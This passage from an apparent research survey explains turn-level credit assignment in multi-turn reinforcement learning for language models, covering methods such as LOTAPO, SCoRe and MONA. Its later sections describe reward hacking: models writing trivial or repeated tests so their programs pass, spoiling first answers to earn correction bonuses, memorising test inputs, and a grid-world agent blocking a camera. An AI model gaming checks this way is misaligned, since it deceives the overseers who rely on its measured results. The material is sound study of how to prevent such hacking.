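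Comparing a turn with the others in its group can change the sign of its credit. For example, a turn with no effect can get a positive credit because the others were harmful. LOTAPO also drops the credit whenever the sign changes. Zhu and colleagues tested both ideas on a three-billion-parameter model, using IGPO, an earlier method that compares likelihoods before and after each turn. The table gives average exact-match accuracy (%) on seven sets of questions.

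| How the method judges a turn | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the turn (IGPO) | 27.3 | 28.2 |
| By removing the turn (LOTAPO) | 28.5 | **32.6** |

The best baseline with only an outcome reward scored 26.3%. Removing turns alone added 1.2 points and the filter alone added 0.9, but together they added 5.3. The published table doesn't include variation between runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the combined gain would appear again if the experiment were repeated. A training step took slightly longer, at 198 seconds compared with 191 for the outcome reward alone.

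LOTAPO can credit early evidence that becomes useful only alongside later evidence, but its trajectories had at most three searches, so its behaviour over long ones is unknown. It also misses the most typical benefit of exploration, which is to change what the model does next. Suppose the model lists the three candidates in turn 1 and uses that list in turn 2 to conclude that only 784 is left. Deleting turn 1 leaves that conclusion in place, so the likelihood of 855 hardly changes and turn 1 gets almost no credit, even though the model would never have reached the conclusion without it.

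Measuring that kind of benefit requires deleting turn 1 and regenerating the later turns, which takes as much compute as sampling continuations. The measurement is harder with Reasoning Cache, because the model has access only to the latest summary in the last turn, and there may be no separate trace of turn 1 to remove.

### When selective credit does harm

In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that directing credit towards the turns that matter can make training worse, although these methods all assume it will help. They trained Qwen3-14B to handle customer requests for a simulated shop, where a program checks the final state of the database. Every version trained on the same batch of trajectories for one update. They scored the models on how much of the required change to the database they made correctly on new tasks.

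| Reward | Turns that received credit | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 52.2 |
| Right or wrong | All | 48.4 |
| Partial credit | All | **56.3** |
| Partial credit | Those with visible progress | 51.0 |
| Partial credit | Random ones | 51.3 |

The result for random turns comes from four runs instead of five. In those four, crediting visible progress scored 49.9%, so choosing turns by progress was no better than choosing them at random.

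Zhou and colleagues explain that the checker detects progress only when the database changes. To exchange a product, the agent has to look up the customer, retrieve the order and find the replacement before it makes that change. A successful run needs a chain of about five to eight such calls, but in 98% of trajectories the checker detected all the progress on a single turn, the final change. Crediting only that turn leaves out the lookups that made the change possible.

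Those lookups resemble exploratory turns because they achieve nothing visible themselves but supply what a later turn needs. A measure of progress that overlooks them has the same fault as the per-trace reward. An accurate value function would have credited the lookups, so the experiment is evidence against crude measures of contribution more than against measuring contribution at all.

Part of the harm also came from the amount of credit rather than its placement. An ordinary shared reward gives every turn the full advantage, so the total credit grows with the number of turns. Zhou and colleagues held the total fixed in a second experiment, with an agent based on Llama 3.1. Putting all the credit on one turn lowered the success rate by 4.8 points compared with spreading it over all turns. Putting it on about three turns with visible progress lowered the rate by 1.7 points, and spreading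 it over every tool call made no clear difference. The ordinary shared reward scored 3.3 points higher than the fixed total spread over all turns, and therefore 5.0 points higher than crediting visible progress. About two thirds of that 5.0-point lead came from the larger total.

They also tried giving each turn credit for all the progress from that point on, which is a discounted future reward with γ = 1. This scored highest of the eight versions in that test, but the difference from spreading the credit evenly was not statistically significant. In a toy problem, concentrated credit did better only when the checker could judge about 80% of the necessary turns separately. In the two real benchmarks they measured, that share was about 15% and 40%.

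The real-model results cover only the first update, so they don't show what happens over a full training run. The tests were also noisy. When Zhou and colleagues re-evaluated the same four trained models, individual scores changed by −4 to +16 points. They dealt with this by testing competing versions in the same batch, which makes the differences between versions more reliable than the individual scores.

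Their control, which moves the extra credit to random turns, is worth copying. If it works as well as the proposed targeting, then the targeting isn't what helped. The published experiments on TRACE and LOTAPO don't appear to include this test. Like GiGPO, both methods add turn-level credit to the shared outcome reward, so they avoid the worst case, in which a turn keeps none of that reward.

Keeping the shared reward may also be reasonable. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) presents CANOPY, which trains small open models on the final outcome only, explores more during training, and limits how far the model drifts. It achieved top results on long interactive tasks. This is compatible with Pernot and Retault's analysis, in which routine turns add noise but don't change the average direction of the update, so more trajectories can substitute for better credit assignment. In Reasoning Cache,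 the 128 units needed for eight one-turn continuations per scored trace would be enough for five more groups of eight three-turn trajectories.

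## Can an early turn be rewarded for progress instead of correctness?

Measuring what a turn contributed takes either many sampled continuations or an accurate value estimate. *Reward shaping* needs less compute. It defines progress in advance and gives a turn a bonus for making some, even if the turn's answer is wrong. However, the model may learn to collect the bonus at the expense of the task.

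### A bonus that cancels out

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to build a bonus that avoids this danger. The engineer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state, such as a rough guess at how close the model is to a solution. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns

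$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the ordinary reward. Whatever potential the engineer chooses, the policy that was best without the bonus is still best with it.

Three turns are enough to show why. Let $s_0$ be the problem, $s_1$ and $s_2$ the states after the first two turns, and $s_3$ the end of the trajectory. The discounted bonuses add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big]=\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

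The potentials of the two middle states cancel, and the potential at the end is 0 by convention, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. No turn can change the starting state, so every trajectory on the problem gains or loses the same amount.

In Mark's problem, $\Phi$ could be the share of the three candidates that the model has dealt with. It is 0 at the start, 1/3 after turn 1, 2/3 after turn 2, and 0 again at the end. With γ = 1, the bonuses are +1/3, +1/3 and −2/3. If only the last answer earns a reward, and that reward is 1, each turn gets 1/3 after the bonuses are added, and the total is still 1.

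Shaping can speed up learning, because turn 1 gets some feedback immediately instead of only after turn 3. But it can't correct a short-sighted objective. In the earlier two-turn example with γ = 0.4, a direct attempt earned 0.46 and a survey 0.33. Shaping subtracts the same $\Phi(s_0)$ from both, so the direct attempt still scores higher. With γ = 0, the bonus shrinks to $-\Phi(s)$, which is fixed before the turn begins and so can't reward any action taken during it.

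An engineer could instead reward each turn for its own correctness plus $\Phi(s_t)-\Phi(s_{t-1})$, and ignore all later rewards. The bonus then uses γ = 1 while the learner uses γ = 0, so the potential terms no longer cancel and the theorem doesn't apply. If $\Phi$ is the chance that the next turn succeeds, a survey now gets 0.05 + 0.70 = 0.75 and a direct attempt gets 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70, before subtracting the same starting potential from both. The survey comes out ahead only because the bonus changes the objective, and a badly chosen $\Phi$ could just as easily change it for the worse.

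### A bonus for correcting the first answer

SCoRe is an early example of a progress bonus for language models. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* to teach a model to find mistakes in its own work without outside feedback. The model answers a problem, receives a fixed instruction saying there might be an error, and answers again. The instruction is the same whether or not the first answer was right.

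When Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash revised its own answers to 500 competition problems from the MATH collection, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, mostly because it abandoned correct answers. Ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning improved both attempts but not the difference between them, and the model soon learned to leave its answer unchanged in most cases. Kumar and colleagues explain that revising properly can do as well on the training problems as giving the best possible first answer and repeating it. The reward doesn't favour proper revision, even though only proper revision carries over to new problems.

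*Escaping the Echo Trap* (2026) describes a related failure in models trained on repeated self-reflection, which copy their earlier reflections to keep their reward.

SCoRe tries to prevent the collapse in two stages:

1. Only the second answer earns a reward. A strong penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written, so the model can't succeed by perfecting its first answer and has to practise revising.
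2. Both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus of $\alpha(r_2-r_1)$, with α set to 10.

The table gives accuracy (%) on the 500 MATH problems, including versions with one part removed.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 |
| Single attempts only | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| SCoRe without stage 1 | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
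| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| Full SCoRe | 60.0 | **64.4** | **+4.4** |

The bonus itself raises second-attempt accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, or nine problems out of 500. On HumanEval's programming problems, SCoRe raised the second-attempt accuracy of an older Gemini model from 56.7% to 64.6%, while its first attempts got slightly worse.

On MATH, SCoRe improved the change in accuracy between attempts by 15.6 points, and 14.4 of those points came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The share of problems that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, although SCoRe also had fewer wrong answers left to fix. On HumanEval, most of the improvement came from correcting wrong answers, which rose from 7.9% to 15.2% of problems.

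### When a wrong first answer would pay

The bonus looks risky, because the easiest way to show improvement is to start badly. Whether a model can profit from this depends on which turn receives the bonus. If the first turn also gets credit for the second turn's reward, discounted by γ, its total is

$$r_1+\gamma\big[r_2+\alpha(r_2-r_1)\big]=(1-\gamma\alpha)\,r_1+\gamma(1+\alpha)\,r_2$$

When γα is greater than 1, the weight on $r_1$ is negative, so a model that expects to get the second answer right earns more by getting the first one wrong. The table uses α = 10 and compares SCoRe's rule with a version that passes the whole later reward back to turn 1.

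| First answer, second answer | Turn 2's credit | Turn 1's credit in SCoRe | Turn 1's credit with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right | 11 | 0 | **11** |
| Right, right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right, wrong | −10 | 1 | −9 |

SCoRe avoids the hazard because Kumar and colleagues set γ to 0 in all their main experiments, so the first attempt is rewarded only for its own correctness. They don't give the hazard as their reason. They also tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, and the model still stopped revising. That run didn't test the hazard, because γα was 0.8 and a correct first answer was still worth slightly more than a wrong one.

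Another safeguard would be to add $\alpha r_1$ to the first turn's reward for a correct answer. This cancels the $-\alpha r_1$ in the second turn, as in the potential-based bonus. With γ = 1 and α = 10, the total reward becomes $r_1+11r_2$.

With its choice of γ, SCoRe doesn't reward exploration, because its first attempt gets the same per-trace reward as a trace in Reasoning Cache. In its bonus, $r_1$ is fixed by the time the model starts its second attempt, so $-\alpha r_1$ acts as a baseline and doesn't affect the average update. The average update is therefore the same as if the second attempt's reward were multiplied by 11. This strengthens the training on revision relative to the training on the first attempt and to the penalty for drifting from the original model, but it doesn't change which revision earns the most after a given first answer.

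### SCoRe on newer models

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) reimplemented SCoRe on two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, keeping both stages and the bonus with α = 10. It used a different test, in which the model receives an argument against its answer, which may be right or wrong, and must decide whether to change it.

Their own method, Self-Disagreement, trains for this. The model answers, writes the strongest case against its answer in a separate context, judges that case and then answers again. Training rewards both answers and the judgement. The table gives each model's average accuracy (%) on nine benchmarks when it faces a counterargument it wrote itself.

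| Model | Answer | Untrained | SCoRe | Self-Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before the challenge | 53.3 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | After the challenge | 50.0 | 53.2 | **55.9** |
| Gemma-2 9B | Before the challenge | 27.0 | 32.9 | 36.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | After the challenge | 19.9 | 31.5 | **37.8** |

SCoRe helped both models, but apparently not by teaching them when to revise. On a separate set of 327 questions with 17 different challengers, Abbasloo and Cheng split each method's gain into the part from better initial answers and the part from better decisions in the same situation. For SCoRe, the part from decisions was −1.3 points on Qwen and +0.2 on Gemma, compared with +11.1 and +14.8 for Self-Disagreement. This doesn't contradict SCoRe's original result, since SCoRe never trained on counterarguments and its original instruction contained none. But it suggests that a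 bonus for correcting mistakes teaches a fairly narrow skill.

Abbasloo and Cheng also report that in their own code, though not under SCoRe's reward, a model learned to degrade its first answer so that it would have something to correct. The reward they settled on removes this incentive. A correct first answer followed by a correct judgement and a correct final answer gets 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4. If the first answer and the counterargument are both wrong, a correct final answer counts double, so the total is 0 + 0.4 + 2 = 2.4. A model that spoils its first answer therefore gains nothing and risks losing the reward for the final answer as well. First-answer accuracy didn't fall in their runs.

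Gemma's first answers after SCoRe training were about four points worse than those of the other trained versions and varied much more between runs. Gemma trained for only 100 steps, and SCoRe holds the first attempt near the original model for the first 50. This is a simpler explanation than the hazard, though the hazard would produce the same results.

### Rewarding segments of reasoning

SCoRe defines progress as a wrong answer becoming right, so a turn can't make progress without producing a correct answer. A finer-grained reward would credit a turn for making a correct answer more likely. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea within a single long trace. It divides the trace into segments at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often mark a change of direction, and treats each segment as an episode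 in meta-reinforcement learning.

To measure progress, the software cuts the reasoning off, tells the model that its time is up and makes it answer. Let $J(c)$ be the chance that this forced answer is correct after reasoning $c$. The progress made by segment $z_j$ is

$$r_{\text{prg}}(z_j;c)=J(c,z_j)-J(c)$$

Training adds this progress to the usual reward for the final answer. Adding up the progress over a whole trace would cancel the middle terms, as in potential-based shaping, and leave only the chance of success at the end minus the chance at the start. The objective avoids this by crediting each segment only for its own progress, where the segment continues reasoning that an earlier version of the model wrote. In the reinforcement learning version, the software stops a trace at a random point and samples several continuations. Half answer immediately and half keep reasoning, so comparing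 them shows whether further reasoning was worthwhile.

Qu and colleagues found a reason to reward progress. They cut off the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at different points. As they let it reason longer, its accuracy rose steadily in traces with 6 to 10 segments, but often didn't rise, and sometimes fell, in traces with 41 to 45. Taking a majority vote over several quick answers partway through worked better than letting the model continue.

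The table compares average accuracy (%) on five sets of mathematics problems after training on the same data.

| Model, 1.5 billion parameters | Before | Final answer only (GRPO) | With progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5 | 55.0 | **55.9** |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9 | 46.0 | **47.1** |

The paper describes this as two to three times the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning, which is correct but makes a difference of about one point sound large. The token savings are more impressive, since the models needed 1.2 to 1.6 times fewer tokens than those trained on the final answer alone to reach the same accuracy. A plain length penalty also shortened the responses, but it cut DeepScaleR's average accuracy to 50.8%.

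Qu and colleagues intend this progress reward to encourage exploratory turns. They write that a segment should make the model more likely to reach the right answer but needn't contain a better solution than the previous segment, and they describe SCoRe as too focused on immediate correctness. But they measure progress by the model's chance of success if it has to answer immediately. In the two-turn example, an answer forced right after turn 1 would probably be correct about 5% of the time if that turn was a survey and 30% if it was a direct attempt, so the progress bonus would favour the direct attempt. The reward for the final answer would still favour the survey, so the overall preference would depend on how the two rewards are weighted.

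In practice the difference is smaller, because a model that has to stop thinking still writes out a short solution and can finish an argument that is nearly complete. Qu and colleagues also found that all the models used a fairly narrow range of strategies, which left little exploration to reward. They expect the method to work better with models that have more strategies to choose from.

### Scoring the search separately

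Progress is easier to measure in search agents because software can check whether a search found anything useful. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to search Wikipedia in turn 1 and answer a question in turn 2. The search can earn up to 0.2 for running properly and up to 0.5 for finding the answer, and a turn 2 answer that exactly matches the correct one earns 1.

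They compared three ways of using these rewards with GRPO. One counts only the final answer. Another adds everything together and gives both turns the same total. The third computes a separate advantage for each turn:

$$A_1=A^{\text{search}}+\alpha A^{\text{answer}},\qquad A_2=A^{\text{answer}}$$

Here α is a discount between 0 and 1. The search gets credit for its own results and for the answer that follows, while the answer gets no credit for the search.

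| Reward | Score for finding the answer (maximum 0.5) | Correct final answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 0.093 | 4.7 |
| Final answer only | 0 | 0 |
| Everything added together | 0.372 | 33.5 |
| Separate credit for each turn | **0.393** | **50.1** |

The zeros come from a model that stopped using the search tool. They make a final reward look weaker than it is, since GRPO with only a final reward averaged 35.1% on seven question sets in another of the paper's comparisons. The last two rows are more informative because both versions receive the same kinds of reward but distribute them differently. Separate credit barely improved the searches but raised final accuracy by 16.6 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from turn 2, whose credit no longer depended on the quality of a search it couldn't change.

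The method doesn't extend easily to more turns because it samples a fresh group of actions at every turn but the last. With groups of eight, it needs 8 trajectories for two turns, 64 for three and 512 for four. For longer tasks, Wei and colleagues used PPO, which relies on a value network instead of these groups, and had a larger language model judge each turn. The gain was much smaller, as average accuracy on the seven sets was 44.7% with turn-level rewards and 43.2% with only a final reward.

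Wei and colleagues also ran a version that splits each trajectory into turns and trains on each turn as a separate task. With a reward for each turn, this version averaged only 29.3%. Such models often scored high on individual turns but low on final answers. Splitting the trajectories hurt accuracy by itself, since accuracy was only 33.5% even when every turn received the final reward. But the lowest scores came from versions that included rewards for individual turns, so turn rewards that look sensible don't prevent poor results if the model isn't learning to improve the final outcome.

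### Paying for a search that rules something out

A search that finds the answer is easy to reward, but turn 2 of Mark's problem is harder to reward because it only shows that 729 won't work. The model's answer is still 990, so SCoRe's bonus is zero. An answer forced at this point would probably still be wrong, so Qu and colleagues' measure might not change either.

A small example shows what a better measure needs. Suppose a problem has three plausible approaches, each equally likely to be the one that works. The model has two turns and can test one approach in each. A successful test gives the answer, and the model can't guess it otherwise. The table shows how three measures of success change during turn 1.

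| What turn 1 achieves | Chance if the model must answer now | Chance with one full turn to continue | Chance of success by the end of turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 → 0 | 1/3 → 1/3 | 2/3 → 1/3 |
| Rules out a wrong approach | 0 → 0 | 1/3 → 1/2 | 2/3 → 1/2 |
| Finds the right approach | 0 → 1 | 1/3 → 1 | 2/3 → 1 |

The forced answer gives no credit for ruling out an approach. Giving the model a full turn to continue, both before and after the search, credits the elimination with +1/6. The value function, in the last column, gives it −1/6 because the model has used up a turn that might have found the answer. The negative score isn't a problem, because a wasted turn scores 1/6 lower, at −1/3, and GRPO only compares turns with others from the same starting point. A progress reward can be negative for a useful failure, as long as it is higher than for a useless one.

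One more turn may not be enough to show the benefit of ruling out an approach. With 20 approaches instead of three, ruling one out raises the next turn's chance of success from 5% to 5.3%, a difference too small for eight continuations to detect reliably. If the model has ten more turns, its chance of succeeding in one of them rises from 50% to 52.6%. Detecting this larger difference takes about a twentieth as many continuations, though each may be ten times as long.

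Counting the approaches that a model has ruled out would take far less compute, and the potential in the first example did this. The count was safe there because the bonuses cancelled. If each turn could keep its bonus, the model would earn as much for wrongly ruling out 784 as for correctly ruling out 729, even though the mistake would make 855 almost impossible to reach. A language model judge could miss the same mistake if the argument looked convincing. Checked answers from later turns would expose it, because continuations from the summary containing the mistake would keep failing.

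## Does rewarding foresight make a model harder to oversee?

Rewarding later success can expose a mistake such as wrongly ruling out 784, but it also reinforces any early turn that raises later scores, whatever the reason. If the checker has a flaw, an early turn that sets up an exploit earns credit when the exploit succeeds. The safety argument for keeping a short-sighted reward is that it doesn't credit the set-up for that later success.

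### Hacks that take more than one turn

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way that the designer wouldn't want if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, divides it into two kinds. In *single-step* reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, such as writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. In *multi-step* reward hacking, the model follows an undesired strategy over several steps, and at least two of those steps are each necessary for the high reward but not sufficient alone. An example is spoiling a first answer to correct it later, which SCoRe's bonus would encourage with γ = 1.

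Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward. Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be harder to notice, because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations that no overseer has seen before.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains the model to choose the action $a$ that maximises

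$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)$$

in state $s_i$. The first term is the immediate reward. The second is *approval*, an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The objective contains no rewards from later steps, so it amounts to a discount factor of zero. Reasoning Cache's per-trace reward is the same objective without the approval.

In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two sources of foresight. In ordinary reinforcement learning, optimisation finds actions that lead to high rewards later, whether or not anyone understands why. In MONA, the overseer has to predict that an action will be useful, so training favours only plans that make sense to the overseer. MONA resembles a progress bonus that each turn keeps, except that the measure of progress must come from the overseer's prediction and can't depend on what happens after the action.

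Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at each step, ordinary reinforcement learning gives the model an incentive to control all the states and rewards from that step onwards, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the current state and the two rewards for the current step. One of those rewards is the approval, so the model still has a reason to make its action look better than it is. The theorem is about what training rewards, so it can't guarantee how a trained model will behave.

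They also prove that if the approval $r^A$ equals the value that the best policy would obtain from the next state, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original task. If $r^A$ comes from an expert's value function instead, the resulting policy is at least as good as the expert.

### A model that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues ran the clearest experiment, which has two turns. In turn 1, the model reads a programming problem and writes ten tests for it. In turn 2, it writes a program, which is then run on those tests. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. They told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

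A separate language model scored each test for validity and correctness, but not for how well the tests covered the problem. The program's reward was the share of tests passed minus a small penalty for length, and the test-writing reward had a tenth of its weight. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary reinforcement learning also credited turn 1 with the program's reward.

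An invented example shows what that changes. Suppose the model writes ten varied tests, one with a wrong expected output, and its program passes six. Or suppose it writes one easy test ten times and its program passes every copy. The scoring model gives 1 point to a correct test and 0.3 to a valid input with a wrong output. The credit, excluding the length penalty and the small rewards for formatting, is as follows.

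| Tests written in turn 1 | Test score after weighting | Program's score in turn 2 | Turn 1's credit, ordinary RL | Turn 1's credit, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests, one wrong | 0.093 | 0.6 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.100 | 1.0 | 1.100 | 0.100 |

Ordinary training favours the easy test by about 0.41, while MONA favours it by only 0.007. MONA therefore removes most of the pressure against good coverage here, though it doesn't reward it, and the model's existing habit of writing varied tests can persist.

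In the real experiment, the first signs of hacking appeared after 300 to 400 training steps. Both models could write a program that capitalised the first and last letters of each word, but the model with ordinary training tested it only on single words or an empty string, while the MONA model also used whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the model with ordinary training typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already sorted and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged, whereas the MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list.

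Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training achieved a higher measured reward than MONA but did worse on separate, high-quality tests that the model hadn't written. Models tried the hack under both methods during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

This is good evidence that crediting an early turn with later rewards can cause reward hacking, since nothing else differed between the methods. We can infer little from it about how often that happens, because the researchers designed the tasks so that hacking would appear and be easy to see.

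### How good does the approval have to be?

Farquhar and colleagues varied the quality of the approval in a small grid world where the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in two boxes and get a reward of 2.

With accurate approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead behaved as intended. As the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent had to optimise over more steps (a longer horizon) to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon that gave good performance without hacking, but the agent hacked again when the horizon was long enough. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

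*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports a small experiment that appears to be the only published follow-up on MONA. In the data released with the original paper, the model hacked in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training. After MONA with ideal approval, it never hacked and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the ideal approval with simple classifiers trained to predict intended and hacked behaviour. The best version never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

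Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack, so a hacking rate of zero isn't reassuring. The classifiers also need examples of hacking to learn from, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that the overseer can't recognise.

Approval based on outcomes fails in a different way. Farquhar and colleagues used another two-turn task, in which the model had only a summary from the first turn to work from in the second. They had a frozen copy of the model finish the task from each summary and used the copy's score as the approval. The model being trained couldn't coordinate with its own later turn, but it learned to write summaries that steered the frozen copy into the same undesired behaviour.

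Sampling continuations from an early turn, as *MURPHY* does for failed programs, is approval of this kind. So is rewarding summaries for the next turn's success, as Wu and colleagues did in one trial. Farquhar and colleagues rank six sources of approval by safety. The safest is an overseer who predicts whether the step would help them finish the task themselves. The least safe is to play out the whole trajectory and use its actual reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of their experiments used the second safest, an overseer who predicts how useful a step will be without seeing what the agent does next.

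### Approval for an exploratory turn

When a model solves problems over several turns, the overseer could be a person or another language model that reads each trace and estimates how much it will help. An overseer who follows the argument in turn 2 of Mark's problem can see that only 784 is left and reward the turn even though its answer is still wrong.

The approval has to be large enough to make up for the wrong answer. In the earlier two-turn example, turn 2 succeeds 70% of the time after a survey and 40% of the time after a direct attempt. Suppose the overseer estimates both chances and always estimates the direct attempt's correctly. Each cell in the last two columns gives the survey's reward first and the direct attempt's second.

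| What the overseer sees in the survey | Approval for the survey | First answer also scored | Only approval counts in turn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of its benefit | 0.70 | 0.75 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.40 |
| Two thirds of its benefit | 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.70 | 0.60 / 0.40 |
| None of its benefit | 0.40 | 0.45 / 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.40 |

If the first answer also earns a reward, training favours the survey only when the overseer recognises more than five sixths of the survey's benefit. If only the last answer matters to the user, an engineer can leave the first answer unscored, and training then favours the survey if the overseer recognises any of its benefit.

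In the last row, a turn might fill its trace with calculations that seem irrelevant until turn 4 needs them. A shared final reward or a discounted future reward could reinforce that turn once the trajectory succeeded, but approval can't, because the overseer saw no reason to expect success. MONA allows the model to explain its plan first, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this makes single-step hacking more likely. The model might learn to write persuasive explanations for useless work, or a convincing argument that wrongly rules out 784.

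### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the loss, using the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. Training with MONA will almost always lead to less measured reward than ordinary training, so it makes sense only where the designer doesn't trust the measured reward.

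MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a long list of special cases that returned the expected output for each test. The length penalty, rather than the short-sighted objective, made this a poor strategy. The researchers therefore advise making each step small enough to evaluate accurately. A Reasoning Cache turn can contain 16,000 tokens, so a hack could easily fit inside one trace. Short-sighted training can also be unsafe in other ways. For example, Norman and Clune's explorer ignores penalties.

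Removing the incentive also doesn't rule out every multi-step hack. Each step of a hack might look best to the overseer, or the model might have acquired a goal elsewhere and choose actions that commit its later turns to that goal. For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve monitoring first rather than use MONA, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some.

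### When the checker is reliable

Move 37 was safe to reward because the rules of Go define winning exactly. A mathematics problem with a known answer is similar, because nothing the model writes in turn 1 can change the correct answer that the verifier uses. The incentive to control later rewards therefore becomes an incentive to solve the problem. Rewarding later success is much less risky there than in the test-writing experiment, where the tests the model wrote in the first turn determined how the second was judged.

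A trajectory can still reach the right number through faulty reasoning. That risk is greater in a system like QED-Nano, where a language model grades proofs, because an early turn could introduce a false step that the grader tends to accept. A reward for later success also trains whatever the model passes between turns, and notes that work well for the model may be hard for people to read, though Reasoning Cache's usual objective doesn't train the summaries.

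*SWE-Marathon* (2026) describes agents attempting elaborate exploits on long programming tasks, several of which took 30 to 40 steps or more. In an audit of 20 tasks, at least one agent tried to cheat on 15, but none of the exploits earned a reward. The attempts used 5 to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task, so they would be attractive if they succeeded. Training with checks this reliable wouldn't reinforce them, even if each turn's reward included outcomes from much later turns.

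Weaker checks are common, though. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks with visible tests of individual features and hidden tests that combined them. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it is probably ordinary bugs in large programs. They also compared finished agents, so their results don't show whether far-sighted training widens the gap.

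In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to counsel a simulated patient over several turns, with up to four replies per conversation. A second model, trained on psychologists' preferences, scored each reply, and every reply in a conversation received the same advantage, based on the average score. The average score kept rising, while performance on an outside benchmark first improved and then fell.

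Training on one reply at a time had produced similar curves and some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once. The shared reward evidently didn't prevent hacking, but nothing in the results suggests that it taught the model to plan hacks across turns. Baldo and colleagues got better results by having another model detect and penalise suspicious patterns during training. Unlike MONA, this works only for hacks that the other model can detect.

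Another option is to remove the early turn's influence over the check. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) warn that a model that writes both programs and tests will write trivial tests if it can see the program. They train two models, rewarding one for passing tests and the other for writing valid tests that the program fails. The programs are as good as or better than those from models trained on human-written tests. The method needs a correct solution to validate each test, so it can't be used for the tasks that worry Farquhar and colleagues most, where nobody has a trustworthy answer.

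Researchers know little about how the length of the reward horizon affects reward hacking in language models. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that the problem may be worse when a model can exploit the reward through a series of actions, but leaves the question to future work. Xiao and colleagues' search agent would be a good test case, since they have already compared γ = 0 with γ = 1 and found that foresight improved accuracy. They could repeat the comparison with a training checker that early turns can influence, then score the answers with an exact checker. If the far-sighted agent lost its lead on the exact scores, it would have used its foresight to exploit the training checker.
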